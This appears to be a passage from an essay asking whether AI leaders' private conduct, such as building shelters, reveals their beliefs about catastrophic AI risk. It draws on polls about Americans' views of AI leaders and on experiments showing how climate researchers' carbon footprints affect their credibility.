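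Researchers could also adapt the design of the mortgage-trader study, comparing AI leaders with people in other industries who are as rich and have been rich for as long. But AI has made few people that rich. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in the shelter example, 50% against 40%, they would need about 390 people in each group. With 50 in each, the study might show whether AI leaders are far more likely to build shelters than the comparison group, but it could reliably detect only gaps of about 27 percentage points or more.

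The simplest test is to ask leaders what they would do differently if they thought catastrophe was more likely. An interviewer could ask Amodei whether he would sell shares, donate faster, move his family or halt a training run if he put the chance of extinction at 50%, or at 5%. If he would change nothing in his private life at any figure, his private life can't reveal his figure, and reporters can stop looking there. If he names a change, they know what to watch for. His answer wouldn't bind him, and a shrewd executive might name something that nobody could observe. But a public answer would give observers a standard that he chose before they knew how he would behave, and reporters could put the same question to Altman, Hassabis and Musk.

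### What audiences can reasonably do

Americans seem to judge warnings about AI separately from the people who give them. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico survey of more than 2,000 adults in September 2026. About two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and only 26% thought AI leaders were giving such warnings as a marketing stunt. Later that month, 74% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If both polls are right, at least about 48% of Americans distrust these leaders but don't regard their warnings as a stunt.

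Experiments about climate scientists suggest that people find it hard to ignore how an adviser lives. *Statements about climate researchers’ carbon footprints affect their credibility* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2016) found in two large online surveys that a researcher's carbon footprint greatly affected how credible people thought the researcher was. For *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support* (2019), the same team asked 3,646 Americans to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher who advised them to save energy and recommended a public policy. When someone in the audience asked about the researcher's home, he described either a modest house with a low energy bill or a large one with a high bill.

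The researcher's conduct greatly affected his credibility but had much less effect on support for his proposal. On a scale from −1 to +1, his credibility averaged 0.51 when he was frugal and 0.07 when he was wasteful. Support for his policy was only about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when he was wasteful, and for the most popular policy, more renewable energy, the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

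Part of the fall in credibility comes from the way the experimenters measured it. One of the six statements in the score was that the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice, and his high energy bill made that plainly false. If people had moved from "agree" to "disagree" on that statement alone, the score would have dropped by 0.17, more than a third of the gap. The participants were also younger and more liberal than most Americans and were reacting to an imaginary talk.

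In a second experiment with 1,772 people, a researcher who had cut his energy use or his flying regained his credibility. People judged him by his current habits. Sparkman and Attari (2020), in *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, compared a scientist with a neighbour who gave the same advice. Living wastefully damaged the scientist's credibility more than the neighbour's. A scientist who had given up flying, meat and cheese was no more credible than one who had merely cut back, and people were, if anything, slightly less interested in following the strictest advocates' advice. An AI leader who sold everything and lived in a rented flat might therefore gain less trust than he expected.

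According to *No One's Perfect*, Attari's article for the magazine Behavioral Scientist, participants also cared more about a researcher's home energy use than about their flying, though flying accounts for much more of a researcher's footprint. The public interest in bunkers looks like the same mistake. A bunker is easy to picture and to draw a moral from, while a decision about when to release a model is technical and made out of public view.

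A speaker's hypocrisy has almost no bearing on whether the climate is warming or how dangerous AI is. Safety test results and the arguments of people with no stake are better evidence of the danger, and we would learn very little from Altman's gas masks even if we knew for certain why he bought them. Conduct matters more for judging whether a leader is sincere, but the likelihood ratio is usually close to 1, meaning that the conduct is about as likely whether the leader is sincere or not.

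The question matters most to someone deciding whether to trust a leader with power. The comparison with climate scientists fails here, because one scientist's flights add almost nothing to global warming, while the head of a leading AI company helps create the danger he describes. The public has good reason to ask whether he keeps his promises, what he does when a safety test goes badly and whether he supports rules that would bind his own company. His conduct in these matters would affect other people's safety even if the public never learned how likely he thinks extinction is.
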